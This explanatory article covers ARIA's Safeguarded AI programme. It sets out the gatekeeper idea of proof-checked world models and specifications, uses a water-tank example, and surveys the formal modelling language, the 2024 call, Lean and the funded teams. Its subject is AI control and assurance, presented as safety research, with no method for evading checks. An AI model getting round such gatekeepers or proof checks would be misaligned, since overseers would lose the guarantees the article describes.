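# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its attempt to build a shared formal modelling language

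## What the programme is and why it wants a language

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that pays for research it considers too speculative, too hard or too interdisciplinary for other funders. The programme runs from 2024 to late 2027. Its current goal, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* home page, is to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, from secure software to power grids, so that what the agents produce carries a mathematical guarantee. Part of the money goes to mathematicians and computer scientists who are designing a formal language for this work. People and AI systems should be able to use the language to describe a real system, state what it must and must not do, and store proofs that it complies.

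Parliament created ARIA by statute, and the agency formally opened in January 2023 with £800 million in funding, according to Physics World's *UK creates ‘high-risk, high reward’ research funding agency*. ARIA answers to Parliament, but programme directors shape and lead its programmes. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed Safeguarded AI and was its first director. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, now directs it.

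### The gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, criticises how AI companies check their models (Dalrymple, 2024). In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. Dalrymple granted that either method can find a problem, but argued that finding none shows little, because the public will try prompts that no tester thought of and will build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly. He wanted an upper limit on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible situation the system might meet, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried.

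Testing can also produce a numerical estimate of risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, accepts that a driverless car with a million safe miles behind it probably fails less than once per million miles. But this estimate assumes that driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to driverless cars and start cutting in front of them, the earlier miles are no longer a reliable guide to the failure rate.

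Dalrymple's alternative was a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that stands between a powerful AI system and the world. Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) first help people write a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, together with limits on what may happen there. Other copies of those models then search for a proof that the AI system would stay within the limits in the world described. A third process retrains the AI system until such a proof can be found. A small, separately verified program checks the proof, and the system goes into service only if the check succeeds. Dalrymple also wanted a cautious backup controller ready to take over whenever the safety check on the main controller fails.

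People have to trust the proof checker and the description of the world, but not the AI that finds the proof. The AI can be a black box and wrong most of the time, because a bad proof will fail the check.

### A water tank

Three terms carry most of the weight in this scheme, and a small example with invented numbers is enough to define them.

A *world model* is a formal description of how a system and its surroundings can behave, including what is uncertain. Suppose a village tank holds up to ten units of water, and a controller runs a pump to keep it full. Each hour, with probability 0.9, the pump outpaces demand and the level rises by one unit, or stays at ten if the tank is full. With probability 0.1, the village draws more than the pump delivers and the level drops by one. The eleven possible levels and the rule for moving between them form a complete world model.

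A *specification* is a precise statement of which behaviours of the modelled system are acceptable, often as a limit on a probability. For example, if the tank starts full, the chance that it runs dry at any time in a year (8,760 hours) must stay below one in 100,000.

A *proof certificate* is a piece of evidence, possibly hard to find but cheap to check, that the model meets the specification. One could simulate the tank for a very long time and count the dry years, but that gives only an estimate. A certificate for the tank can be a danger score. Give the level x the score (1/9)^x, so that an empty tank scores 1 and a full one about three ten-billionths. At every level from one to nine, the average score an hour later is exactly the score now:

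0.9 × (1/9)^(x+1) + 0.1 × (1/9)^(x−1) = (1/9)^x × (0.1 + 0.9) = (1/9)^x

At level ten the water cannot rise further, so the average score rises each hour by 0.8 × (1/9)^10. A standard theorem about random processes caps the chance of reaching score 1 (an empty tank) within a year at the starting score plus all the hourly increases. That comes to (1 + 0.8 × 8,760) / 9^10, or about two in a million, which is well within the specification. Finding the score took a trick, but checking it takes only ten short sums. For mathematical proofs in general, Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a trustworthy checker would be a few hundred lines of human-written code.

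An engineer may not know that the pump's success rate is exactly 0.9. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals that opened the theory work, addresses this by calling for models that describe a whole class of possible worlds, with the limit on harm holding in each. The tank's score meets this requirement to a modest extent, because it works for any success rate of 0.9 or higher, even if the rate varies from hour to hour within that range.

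The guarantee does not cover a burst pipe, because the model contains no pipes. Every guarantee of this kind is relative to its world model, and sceptics' main objection is that the real world may be too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that modelling at least puts them in writing. They add that an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans only in a world that can be modelled accurately. This second reply suggests that an accurate model can exist, but not that a person could read it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and readability may conflict when modelling human behaviour. They propose leaving people's choices open and requiring the proof to cover every behaviour in a stated range.

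A specification such as "the tank almost never runs dry" is easy to write in mathematics, but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is hard, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it. The programme has therefore aimed at engineered systems whose failures can be measured.

### The parts of the programme

ARIA divides the work into technical areas, or TAs, and the tank can be followed through them. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, sets out the current scheme. TA1, Tooling, has four parts:

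- TA1.1, Theory, settles what a tank model, a limit on running dry and a certificate are, mathematically, and how to write them down. This is the theory track, and the language is its business.
- TA1.2, Infrastructure, builds the software that stores these things, keeps track of their versions and performs the ten sums, at a scale of many AI agents working at once.
- TA1.3, Interaction Paradigms, designs the means by which a water engineer can read the model, notice the missing pipe and correct it.
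- TA1.4, Socio-Technical Integration, asks who decides that one dry year in 100,000 is acceptable, and why a regulator should believe a proof that somebody else produced.

TA2, Applications, tests the tools on real problems, starting with cybersecurity. Until May 2026, TA2 was machine learning and Applications was TA3, so older documents use those numbers. ARIA had by then cancelled the machine-learning area, and Applications took its number.

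The theory track came first because, as ARIA told applicants, most of the programme depended on whether the theory made progress. The track is meant to produce a single dissertation-length document, the reference definition, which fixes the language's syntax (what one may write) and semantics (what the writing means). The people building the infrastructure were to work from it.

### Why one language

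Engineers already have many modelling languages. Differential equations describe water in pipes and current in cables. Markov chains, of which the tank is one, describe systems that jump at random between states. Petri nets, in which tokens move around a network of places, suit factories and supply chains. Each has its own tools and specialists, and ARIA counted it as part of the problem that the field has split into clusters whose members do not know one another's abstractions. A real system can need models from several clusters. Dalrymple's example was a lockdown, which changes the demand on the power grid, while a vaccine project changes the epidemic that caused the lockdown. Someone who wants a guarantee about the grid in a pandemic has to join models from three traditions by hand, and a proof about any one model does not cover the connections between them.

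Dalrymple and Ammann both want a "meta-ontology", a common ground on which specialists can define their own modelling languages and still connect the results. People who use Petri nets, for example, would keep them and gain an agreed account of how a Petri net connects to a differential equation. Dalrymple rejected a single language with everything built in, citing *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, which argues that hand-built descriptions of the world's complexity are never finished and that builders should supply only general methods for capturing it. Ammann makes the same point more practically, saying that settling on any one existing language would limit the range of applications too early.

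An existing proof assistant such as Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument, is not enough on its own. One can in principle define all these models in Lean, and ARIA wanted applicants to state their problems in terms that Lean could encode. But defining Petri nets and differential equations in the same library does not provide a theory of how the two combine, which somebody still has to work out.

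The other reason for a language is that people have to be able to read the specifications and the world model. Ammann writes that AI agents now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and nobody can inspect it all. Machine-checked proofs remove the need to inspect it, but the guarantee then depends on the specifications and the assumptions in the world model. Dalrymple insisted that teams of humans audit those, since trust in the whole certificate depends on them. People could not realistically audit a model that consisted of a million lines of simulation code or the weights of a neural network.

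ARIA's favourite precedent for its language is Edgar Codd's work on databases. In 1970 Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed that a database should present its contents as tables, with a small algebra for combining them, however the machine stored the data. SQL, the query language that grew out of his model, became the standard way to query a database. In its 2024 call, ARIA said that in the best case its own language would become a new foundation for managing knowledge, suited to uncertain information and to AI as Codd's model was to fixed records. Ammann repeats the comparison and expects AI agents to be the heaviest users. The hope is that once a model's meaning is defined in one place, anyone can write storage, checkers or editors for it, and work by people who don't know each other will fit together. ARIA also hoped for users well outside AI safety, such as climate modellers and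 insurers.

The comparison makes the project look somewhat more promising than it is. Codd needed a handful of operations on one kind of object, the table, while ARIA wants one language to cover many kinds of model, several kinds of uncertainty, and the proofs. SQL also spread because companies built products on it, and a language definition alone cannot make that happen.

### Composition, categories and string diagrams

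To compose systems is to build a whole out of parts, and *compositionality* is the property that facts about the whole can be derived from facts about the parts and how they are connected. Without it, the number of cases to check grows very quickly. One tank has 11 levels, but ten connected tanks have 11^10 combinations of levels, about 26 billion, and checking a score on each is impractical. It is better to prove something about each tank and combine the proofs. The proof for a lower tank may assume that the upper tank keeps supplying it, and that assumption must then be proved too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists building systems from smaller verified components among its priorities. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that one can state what safe driving means for a whole car without being able to state formally what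 its image-recognition component should do.

Most of the funded work is based on category theory, the mathematics of composition. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. If an arrow f runs from A to B and an arrow g from B to C, they combine into an arrow g∘f from A to C. If a third arrow h starts at C, it doesn't matter which pair is combined first, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f. Every object also has an arrow to itself that does nothing, written id. For the tank, the set of eleven levels can be an object and the hourly change an arrow from that object to itself, represented by an 11-by-11 table of probabilities. Combining the arrow with itself means multiplying the table by itself, which gives the two-hour change. In another category the arrows might be ordinary functions, with no chance involved, but the same laws hold. Ammann is betting that Petri nets, electronic circuits and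 the rest are all diagrams in this sense, objects related under specific rules, and that one foundation can therefore support them all.

A *string diagram* is a drawing of boxes joined by wires that has an exact mathematical meaning as a composite process. Each wire stands for an object and each box for an arrow. Boxes drawn in sequence are composed, and boxes drawn side by side run in parallel, which requires a category with a rule for placing things next to each other, written ⊗. In a drawing of the tank, a wire carrying the water level enters a controller box, and a wire carrying the pump setting runs from there to a box for the tank. Engineers have long sketched such pictures, but string diagrams come with a theorem that if one drawing can be bent into another without cutting or reconnecting any wire, both denote the same process. For example, sliding a box f on one wire past a box g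 on a parallel wire changes nothing, so (f ⊗ id)∘(id ⊗ g) = (id ⊗ g)∘(f ⊗ id). Feeding the new water level back into the controller creates a loop, and loops need a further rule that not every category has.

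## What the 2024 call asked for

ARIA accepted applications for the theory track from 11 April to 28 May 2024. The call is the closest thing the language has to a design brief. ARIA wanted one framework that could describe power lines, radio channels, goods in transit, epidemics and the delays in a firm's business processes, along with the software that controls such systems. It also wanted the descriptions to be short, even if they took more computing.

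ARIA's most ambitious hope was that the framework would one day contain an integrated model of every process relevant to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A worldwide network of AI systems would use that model to keep one another, and all other AI systems, within agreed limits of risk.

The requirements fill three pages, and ARIA gave some more weight than others. It wrote that models "should" combine several kinds of uncertainty, that people "should" be able to join models together, and that the language "should" have version control. The language "could" also compare models, check several sorts of certificate and handle large neural networks. Each applicant was to pick one subproblem that the finished language might plausibly depend on, and ARIA did not expect to fund anyone who claimed to take on the whole list.

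### Systems and uncertainty

ARIA named about two dozen kinds of model and hoped that the language could represent "many, if not all" of them. They fall into five families:

- Petri nets, in which the tokens might be lorries and the places depots.
- Differential equations relate a quantity to how fast it changes. The list includes equations over space as well as time, equations with constant random jitter, and equations with sudden random jumps.
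- Markov processes, such as the village tank, have a next state that depends only on the present one. ARIA also wanted versions in which someone chooses an action at each step, and games between players who each see only part of the state.
- Hybrid systems mix smooth change with abrupt switches. A room warms gradually until the thermostat cuts the heating.
- Probabilistic models include diagrams of which variables influence which, and programs that make random choices as they run. ARIA counts a large language model as a program of this sort, since it picks each word at random from a distribution.

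The call asked for three kinds of uncertainty in the same model. *Stochasticity* is ordinary chance with known odds, like the tank's 0.9. *Nondeterminism* covers events with no known odds, such as an operator opening a valve. *Partiality* means that a process may never produce a result, as when a program hangs. ARIA suggested credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, as a starting point for combining the first two.

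### Joining and comparing models

The call has three ways of putting models together, and the tank can illustrate each.

Suppose the pump normally runs on mains power and sometimes on a diesel generator. ARIA refers to these ways of running as modes, phases or regimes. Each mode has its own table of probabilities. The joined model adds the rules for switching between modes, for example that the mains fails with probability one in 1,000 each hour and that an operator may switch back at any time.

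If two tanks share a pipe, each tank's model includes the flow through it. The joined model keeps only the pairs of histories in which the water leaving the upper tank matches the water entering the lower one. The two systems run in parallel and must match at their interface.

Finally, the output of one model can set the parameters of another. A weather model produces a temperature, and in hot weather people use more water, so the pump outpaces demand less often. Say that its success rate falls to 0.85 on a hot day. The danger score (1/9)^x no longer works, because its average an hour later is now

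0.85 × (1/9)^(x+1) + 0.15 × (1/9)^(x−1) ≈ 1.44 × (1/9)^x

The score rises by 44% in an average hour, so the proof that the tank almost never runs dry no longer holds, even though the tank itself is unchanged. A new proof would need facts about how often hot days come. ARIA stressed that all three kinds of joining should work between models of different types, and the weather model here might well be a differential equation with random noise.

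People also need to swap one model for another. In the strictest case, the two models match step for step, as when one records the water in the tank and the other records the space left. A *sound abstraction* is a simpler model that permits everything the detailed one can do. For example, if a sound abstraction groups the eleven levels into "empty", "low" and "fine", anything impossible in it is also impossible in the detailed model.

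An *approximation* bounds how far the two models can differ, but small differences add up. Two models that differ by at most one in a million per hour can differ by almost one in a hundred over a year. The tank's limit was one dry year in 100,000, so an approximate model would have to be accurate to about one in a billion per hour to be useful.

### Certificates, neural networks and versions

The claims to certify compare probabilities at different times and must hold for every starting condition in some range. For instance, if a tank starts at any level of five or more, either the chance that it is dry at noon is below 0.001, or the chance that an alarm has sounded by eleven is at least 0.99. ARIA wanted the language to check at least two kinds of certificate for such claims and to accept new kinds later. Candidates included the reasoning logs of automatic constraint solvers, trees that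 split a problem into cases until a simple bound settles each one, and danger scores learned by a neural network.

The controller under test may be a neural network. ARIA set the scale at 10^8 parameters, which is large for a controller but far smaller than a frontier language model. ARIA wanted the language to represent the network's internal structure rather than treat it as a black box. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they compute a linear function on each region of inputs, and a proof can use that structure. The language was also to cover controllers built from several parts, such as a main network with a cautious backup, or one that searches ahead through possible moves.

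ARIA wanted version control that would carry a small change in one component through to the model of the whole system and require only a small repair to the proof. If an engineer replaces one pump in a network of ten tanks, someone should have to redo that tank's ten sums and check what its neighbours assumed about it, while every other proof stands. Dougherty (2024), in the mailing-list post *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, asked why programmers' existing tools would not be enough. Git records changes to files, and lockfiles pin the exact version of everything a project depends on. These tools would do part of the job, since a lockfile can identify the files that depend on the pump, but it can't identify the proofs that still hold after the change.

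### Harm below a limit in every model

ARIA took from the computer scientist Jeannette Wing the idea that a system description should define a whole class of probabilistic models instead of one. A deployment is then correct if, for every model M in the class,

P_M(harm caused by the deployment) ≤ p

where p is a limit that society has set.

The standard is very different from averaging. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the pump is sound, and allows a 1% chance that it is faulty and works only 40% of the time. A faulty pump would almost certainly empty the tank within the year, so the average chance of a dry tank is about 1%. Under ARIA's standard, if the class includes the faulty pump, the guarantee fails, however unlikely the fault is. If the engineer leaves the faulty pump out, the guarantee holds but offers no protection against it. A very wide class can make everything unprovable,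 but a proof over a narrow class can be valid without applying to the real world. The call has no rule for choosing the class, so the people who write and audit the model have to decide what to include.

The phrase "caused by the deployment" also needs a definition, and Dalrymple offered one in the founding thesis, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024). The world model runs twice, with all the unknowns turning out the same way both times, once with the AI controller and once with the AI doing nothing. Harm counts as caused by the deployment if a person is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The specification requires the probability of such harm to be below 10^−4, or one in 10,000.

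This works well for an AI that could introduce new dangers but badly for the tank. If doing nothing means leaving the pump off, the village goes dry in the second run anyway, so even a useless controller passes. A water company would also want the plain limit on dry years. Dalrymple's formula also averages over a single distribution of unknowns, which is weaker than a limit that holds for "every model in the class". In a later revision of the thesis, ARIA added worst-case search to the operations a specification language would need.

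### The terms

ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, or roughly £220,000 to £350,000 each. This funding would last until September 2025. In March 2025 ARIA would decide on a second phase, which would run until September 2026 with an estimated budget of £1.9 million. The teams were to explore in the first phase and converge on one solution in the second, when a single lead author would write the reference definition.

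ARIA asked applicants to propose theory. The only software it wanted at that stage was for mathematical experiments, theory developed in a proof assistant, and early prototypes. All work had to be open, with papers under a Creative Commons licence, code under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, and any patents under a pledge not to use them aggressively. According to the founding thesis, this was because ARIA imagined parties around the world using the tools to check certificates from each other's AI systems, and a patchwork of private rights would get in the way.

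Each team proposed its own criteria, such as proving three stated properties of a construction, and ARIA set no performance target. Twice a year, ARIA would survey all the teams in confidence to find out whether other teams were using a team's results, whether that team was using theirs, how well it collaborated, and whether its work excited anyone outside the programme. ARIA described this as a rough stand-in for the team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that credits each player with the average difference they make to a group.

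The survey suits a field that ARIA thought too fragmented, since it rewards specialists for learning one another's methods. However, its results are only weak evidence that an engineer could use the language. ARIA said it might define better measures once the applications teams had produced test problems, but called the idea speculative.

The call was open to any approach compatible with probability and causal reasoning, but most of the themes it welcomed, and much of the thinking behind it, came from category theory. Five weeks earlier, ARIA had chosen a group of researchers centred on applied category theory and gathered them in Birmingham. According to ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), the group was moving towards the view that systems and specifications belong in two separate mathematical structures, with proofs as the links between them.

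### The aim as restated in 2026

In May 2026 ARIA restated the aim as a "meta-ontology". Dalrymple had given the framework of ordinary differential equations as one example of a meta-ontology in 2024. The May 2026 thesis also repeats, nearly word for word, the first thesis's ambition to drop most assumptions about a system's *state space*, the set of all conditions the system can be in.

The tank's state space has eleven members. ARIA does not want to assume that a state space is finite, that its members are separate points, or even that finitely many numbers can specify a state. The temperature along a metal rod violates all three assumptions, since it has a value at every point of the rod. ARIA requires only *σ-compactness*. A compact space is, roughly, one that finitely many small patches can always cover, and a σ-compact space is the union of a sequence of compact pieces. The whole number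 line is not compact, but it is σ-compact, because the stretches from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on eventually reach every point.

The σ-compactness condition is meant to support the method Dalrymple envisaged in the 2024 thesis, which cuts a large or unbounded state space into compact pieces and uses a numerical certificate on each. But the space of all temperature profiles of a rod is not σ-compact under the usual measure of distance, and becomes so only under a looser notion of closeness. Partial differential equations, which ARIA has wanted from the start, will therefore need some care.

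In its 2026 thesis, ARIA now also wants the theory track to deliver a library of results about which properties still hold when people combine models, in addition to the definition of the languages. The thesis extends ARIA's examples to compilers, operating systems and processor memory. ARIA had already widened the toolkit beyond physical control systems in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

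### Whether existing languages would do

ARIA left applicants to make part of the case against existing tools, telling them to name earlier work on their problem and explain where it fell short. The existing tools are good, but each has limits. Modelica, a language for simulating machines and buildings, lets engineers connect components at matching ports, much like ARIA's composition by interface, but its models carry no proofs. PRISM, a program developed by British academics, computes the probability that a Markov process goes wrong. It would solve the village tank example in moments, and recent versions accept a range in place of an exact success rate. However, it struggles with very large numbers of states and has no general treatment of differential equations. KeYmaera X, from Carnegie Mellon University, proves the safety of hybrid systems such as braking trains, but does not cover probability.

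Before the call, ARIA had stated that languages for digital twins (computer replicas of physical systems), such as Modelica and Microsoft's DTDL, could not adequately express probabilistic models or keep track of their versions, let alone hold proofs about neural controllers. The criticism is fair, but Lean is a stronger competitor to ARIA's planned language than either of them. Lean can in principle express all of this mathematics, and in 2026 it became much harder to argue that Lean proofs are too laborious to write.

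Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in September the company's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. The same month, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and formulated its results fully in Lean.

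On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that an independent checker, written in another programming language, checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

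A result from October is closer to ARIA's concerns, because it is about software that people run. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic took existing tests that feed a program many odd inputs, and turned each into a claim that no input below a set size can crash the program. The proofs run to some 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof assistant older than Lean, according to a Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). They also rest on a world model, since the guarantees hold for a modelled processor and a modelled version of the Linux operating system, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs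 for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out.

An existing proof assistant can already express a world model, a specification and a proof for a real system, and AI can do most of the writing. This is a strong argument against inventing a language merely to make proofs possible, but it applies much less to water and electricity systems. A processor's makers publish an instruction set and undertake to follow it, whereas a village's demand for water has no published specification. Claims about water or electricity supply may also involve probabilities, which a claim that a program never crashes does not.

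The Riemann hypothesis also had the advantage that its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. The community used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. For a power grid, someone would have to write the statement, and no check on the logic would catch a mistake in it. Even the Navier–Stokes result is a theorem about equations, and does not establish whether they describe the water in a particular leaking pipe. The University of York has asked how anyone knows that a model represents the assumptions and limits on which a safety claim depends, which a proof checker cannot settle in any language.

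Some people think Lean will become the shared modelling language anyway. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro believes the only practical route to assurance is to model systems formally with "tools like Lean". A commenter on the forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that several engineering disciplines, such as chemical physics, are already putting their basic models into proof assistants. If AI can write 13 million lines in 11 days, it could presumably define Petri nets, random differential equations and the connections between them in a few weeks. ARIA accepted a similar argument in 2025, when it cancelled its machine-learning area because it expected frontier models to acquire the skills by default. A sceptic could make the same argument about modelling languages.

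ARIA gives Lean a role but does not rely on it alone. The 2024 thesis cites Lean as a way to verify the small programs that check certificates, and ARIA's 2025 call for the software listed a Lean server as one of seven proof systems to support. In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA argues that "today's proof infrastructure was designed for humans", with text files and a checker that works through steps one at a time. It says fleets of AI agents need something faster and more parallel. ARIA also doubts that a conventional proof about a neural network running a power grid will always be practical, and prefers numerical certificates that take little computation to check.

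There is some evidence that Lean is slow at large calculations. In a November Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed to a Lean library that confirms the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 10^8, a task that is mostly calculation. The library has 240 million lines, and building it took over 240,000 processor hours on a supercomputer, or about 27 years on one processor. Safety certificates for physical systems also tend to be long calculations over many small regions. However, slow calculation is a reason to build better software, which one could do while keeping Lean as the language.

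The remaining argument for a new language is the need for agreed meanings. An AI asked to connect a Petri net to a differential equation in Lean will come up with some definition, and Lean will accept any correct proof based on it. Suppose a tank reaches its overflow level at the very moment a token arrives to open the drain. Either the overflow or the drain has to go first, and the order can change the probability of a flood. Two agents could choose different orders, each with correct proofs, and their models would be incompatible. A reference definition would fix the order for both, and it could be written as a Lean library.

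## The teams that were funded and how the plan narrowed

ARIA had expected to make 10 to 16 awards from its 2024 call for theory, and it made 22. If the first-year budget stayed at £3.5 million, teams received an average of about £160,000, enough for a researcher or two. Most of the leaders are academics in Britain, but ARIA also funded groups in Pisa and Tallinn, a company, three small research organisations and two people with no institution. Several people belong to more than one team. Matteo Capucci, for instance, leads one project on logic and works on another.

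*Category Theorists in AI*, by the mathematician John Baez (February 2025), lists nine of the projects as category theory, without claiming to be complete. At least two more belong on the list. Three young researchers at the Topos Institute in Berkeley, California, wrote the proposal for one of the nine. After ARIA funded it, they moved to Britain to work at a new branch of the institute.

By approach, the 22 projects were as follows, with the label that ARIA gave each one in August 2026:

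| Approach | Leader | Institution | Aim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General theories of systems | David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | A framework for building and auditing models made of parts | Active |
| | Fernando Rosas | University of Sussex | Finding the right level of detail for a world model | Active |
| | Nicola Gambino | University of Manchester | Open questions about profunctors, a general notion of connection | Active |
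| | David Corfield | Independent | Philosophical concepts for logic, types and causes | Active |
| Probability | Ohad Kammar | University of Edinburgh | A calculus for random processes | Closed |
| | Fabio Zanasi | University College London | Complete rules for string diagrams of random processes | Closed |
| | Sam Staton | University of Oxford | Imprecise probability, random dynamics and version control | Active |
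| | Vanessa Kosoy | ALTER | Learning when hypotheses describe only part of the world | Closed |
| | Filippo Bonchi | University of Pisa | Distances between processes | Active |
| Logics and certificates | Alessandro Abate | University of Oxford | Certificates that do not assume one model or one fixed specification | Active |
| | Mirco Giacobbe | University of Birmingham | Danger scores for claims about behaviour over time | Active |
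| | Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Robert Atkey | Southampton and Heriot-Watt; Strathclyde | One logic for neural networks and the systems that contain them | Active |
| | Matteo Capucci | Independent | A framework for classifying and connecting specification languages | Active |
| | Pawel Sobocinski | Tallinn University of Technology | Specification languages made of diagrams | Active |
| | Vineet Rajani, Dominic Orchard | University of Kent | Types that limit the cost of a random program | Active |
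| Concurrency | Nobuko Yoshida | University of Oxford | Communication protocols with probabilities | Closed |
| | Alexandra Silva | University College London and Cornell | Proofs about random programs that run at the same time | Closed |
| | Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn University of Technology | Petri nets that change mode | Active |
| | Alex Kavvos | University of Bristol | World models made of events | Active |
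| Tools | Radu Calinescu | University of York | One framework for building and checking random models | Active |
| | Jade Master, Zans Mihejevs | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) | A type theory for programming with categories | Closed |
| | Stefano Gogioso | Hashberg Ltd | Faster calculations for verifying neural networks | Closed |

### Nine smaller lines of work

ARIA published the teams' aims but not their results. A team's papers did not necessarily come from its ARIA grant, because several team leaders had already worked on the same questions for years. The aims are mainly useful as a guide to what ARIA thought the language might need.

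Rosas is asking how much detail a world model can leave out. He uses computational mechanics, which groups together all the past histories of a system that lead to the same forecast. These groups form the smallest model that predicts as well as the full record. In the village tank, the next level depends only on the present one, so all histories that end at the same level belong in one group, and the smallest model needs all eleven levels. An engineer who kept only "high" (five and above) and "low" would lose information needed for the forecast, since a tank at level five can drop to "low" within the hour and a tank at level ten cannot. Programmers call an abstraction leaky when its users still need the details it hides. Rosas wants a theory that separates leaky abstractions from effective ones.

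In November 2025 ARIA listed Kavvos's project as "Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics and World Models". Kripke semantics is the standard way to interpret words such as "necessarily". In it, a claim is necessary at one state if it holds at every state reachable from there. Kavvos's version also keeps the evidence for each change of state, so that a proof in the logic can serve as a certificate. By August 2026 the project's title was "Event Structures as World Models". An event structure is a set of events with two relations between them, one for which events must come before others and one for which events rule each other out. If ten distant tanks each open a valve once, a model that proceeds step by step has to allow for 10! (3,628,800) orders in which the valves might open, while an event structure needs only ten events with no relations between them.

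Yoshida's team worked on protocols. A *session type* fixes the order of messages between programs. For example, a sensor sends the water level, the controller replies with a pump setting, and the cycle repeats. If a controller sends a message out of turn, a compiler can reject it before anyone runs it. Yoshida planned to add probabilities and to interpret the result as a Petri net with random choices. A protocol could then include a 1% chance that each hourly reading goes missing. If the losses are independent, the chance that any given three readings in a row all go missing is one in a million, but the chance of this happening at some point in the 8,760 hours of a year is almost 1%. A controller that fails after three missed readings would break the tank's limit by a wide margin.

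Silva's project set out to extend Outcome Logic, a system for proving either that a program is correct or that a bug can really happen, to programs that make random choices while other programs are running. This is difficult because the probability of a result can depend on the scheduler, which decides what runs next. Suppose one program flips a fair coin and stores the result as x, while two others run alongside it, one setting y to heads and the other setting y to tails, and the later write wins. If the order of the two writes doesn't depend on the coin, x and y agree half the time, but a scheduler that can take the coin into account can order the writes so that they always agree. A proof about such a system has to hold for every scheduler or state which ones it excludes.

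Bonchi studies distances between processes, which the language needs for approximation. A pump that works 90% of the time and one that works 90.01% of the time fail a test for exact equality, though their users would not notice the difference. A distance measures that difference, here 0.0001. Anyone building a large model also needs to know how combining its parts affects these distances. When processes run side by side, the differences at worst add up, so ten pumps of the first kind differ from ten of the second by at most 0.001. Existing theories of this kind mostly work in a "Cartesian" setting, where one can freely copy any value. Bonchi wants a theory for the "monoidal" setting, which is also the setting of string diagrams. That setting does not assume that every value can be copied, which matters for random processes because two copies of one reading always agree but two separate readings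 may not.

Gambino's project is the most purely mathematical on the list. It studies *profunctors*, which extend the idea of a relation by recording all the ways two things are connected, not just whether they are. Suppose two pipes run from a reservoir to junction A and four from A to a village, while three run from the reservoir to junction B and one from B to the village. There are then 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11 routes in total. Composing two profunctors combines connections in the same way, and also keeps track of which routes count as the same when the junctions can be transformed. Gambino's open questions concern a version with several inputs. They may matter to the language because DOTS, the general theory of systems that later became central to the plan, builds systems by plugging several parts into one.

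At Kent, Rajani and Orchard want a compiler to check how many resources a program uses. An ordinary type describes the data that a program takes and returns, and a *graded* type adds a quantity such as time. If one program takes at most three seconds and the next takes at most five, the compiler adds the grades and accepts a limit of eight seconds for running both in sequence. For programs that make random choices, the types also need to track averages. A controller that retries a sensor until it gets a reading has no maximum number of attempts, but if each attempt has a 90% chance of success, it needs only about 1.1 on average. ARIA describes the aim as letting engineers use type checking to enforce limits on the resources that machine-learning models use.

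Gogioso's company proposed to verify neural networks with a method from the simulation of quantum computers. Both tasks involve multiplying many tables of numbers and adding up the products, and the order of the work greatly affects how much computation is needed. For example, ten tanks in a row might each have 11 possible levels and interact only with their neighbours, which gives an 11-by-11 table for each of the nine links. A sum over every combination of levels has about 26 billion terms, but working along the row and summing over one tank at a time takes 9 × 11^2 = 1,089 multiplications. The saving disappears if every tank affects every other. The best order is hard to find for a complicated network, so "hyper-optimised" contraction software searches for a good one. Gogioso planned to combine this software with automated reasoning.

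Corfield, a philosopher, has the least specific brief. ARIA expects him to draw on logic, type theory and the study of causes to develop concepts that the other teams can use. In a comment on Baez's post, he said he was working on the kinds of inference distinguished by the American philosopher Charles Peirce. One of these is abduction, or reasoning from an effect to its likely cause, such as inferring from a fall in the water level that a pump may have failed. People use abduction when they write a world model, whereas a proof checker handles only deduction, the step from the model to its consequences.

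### From many theories to three parts

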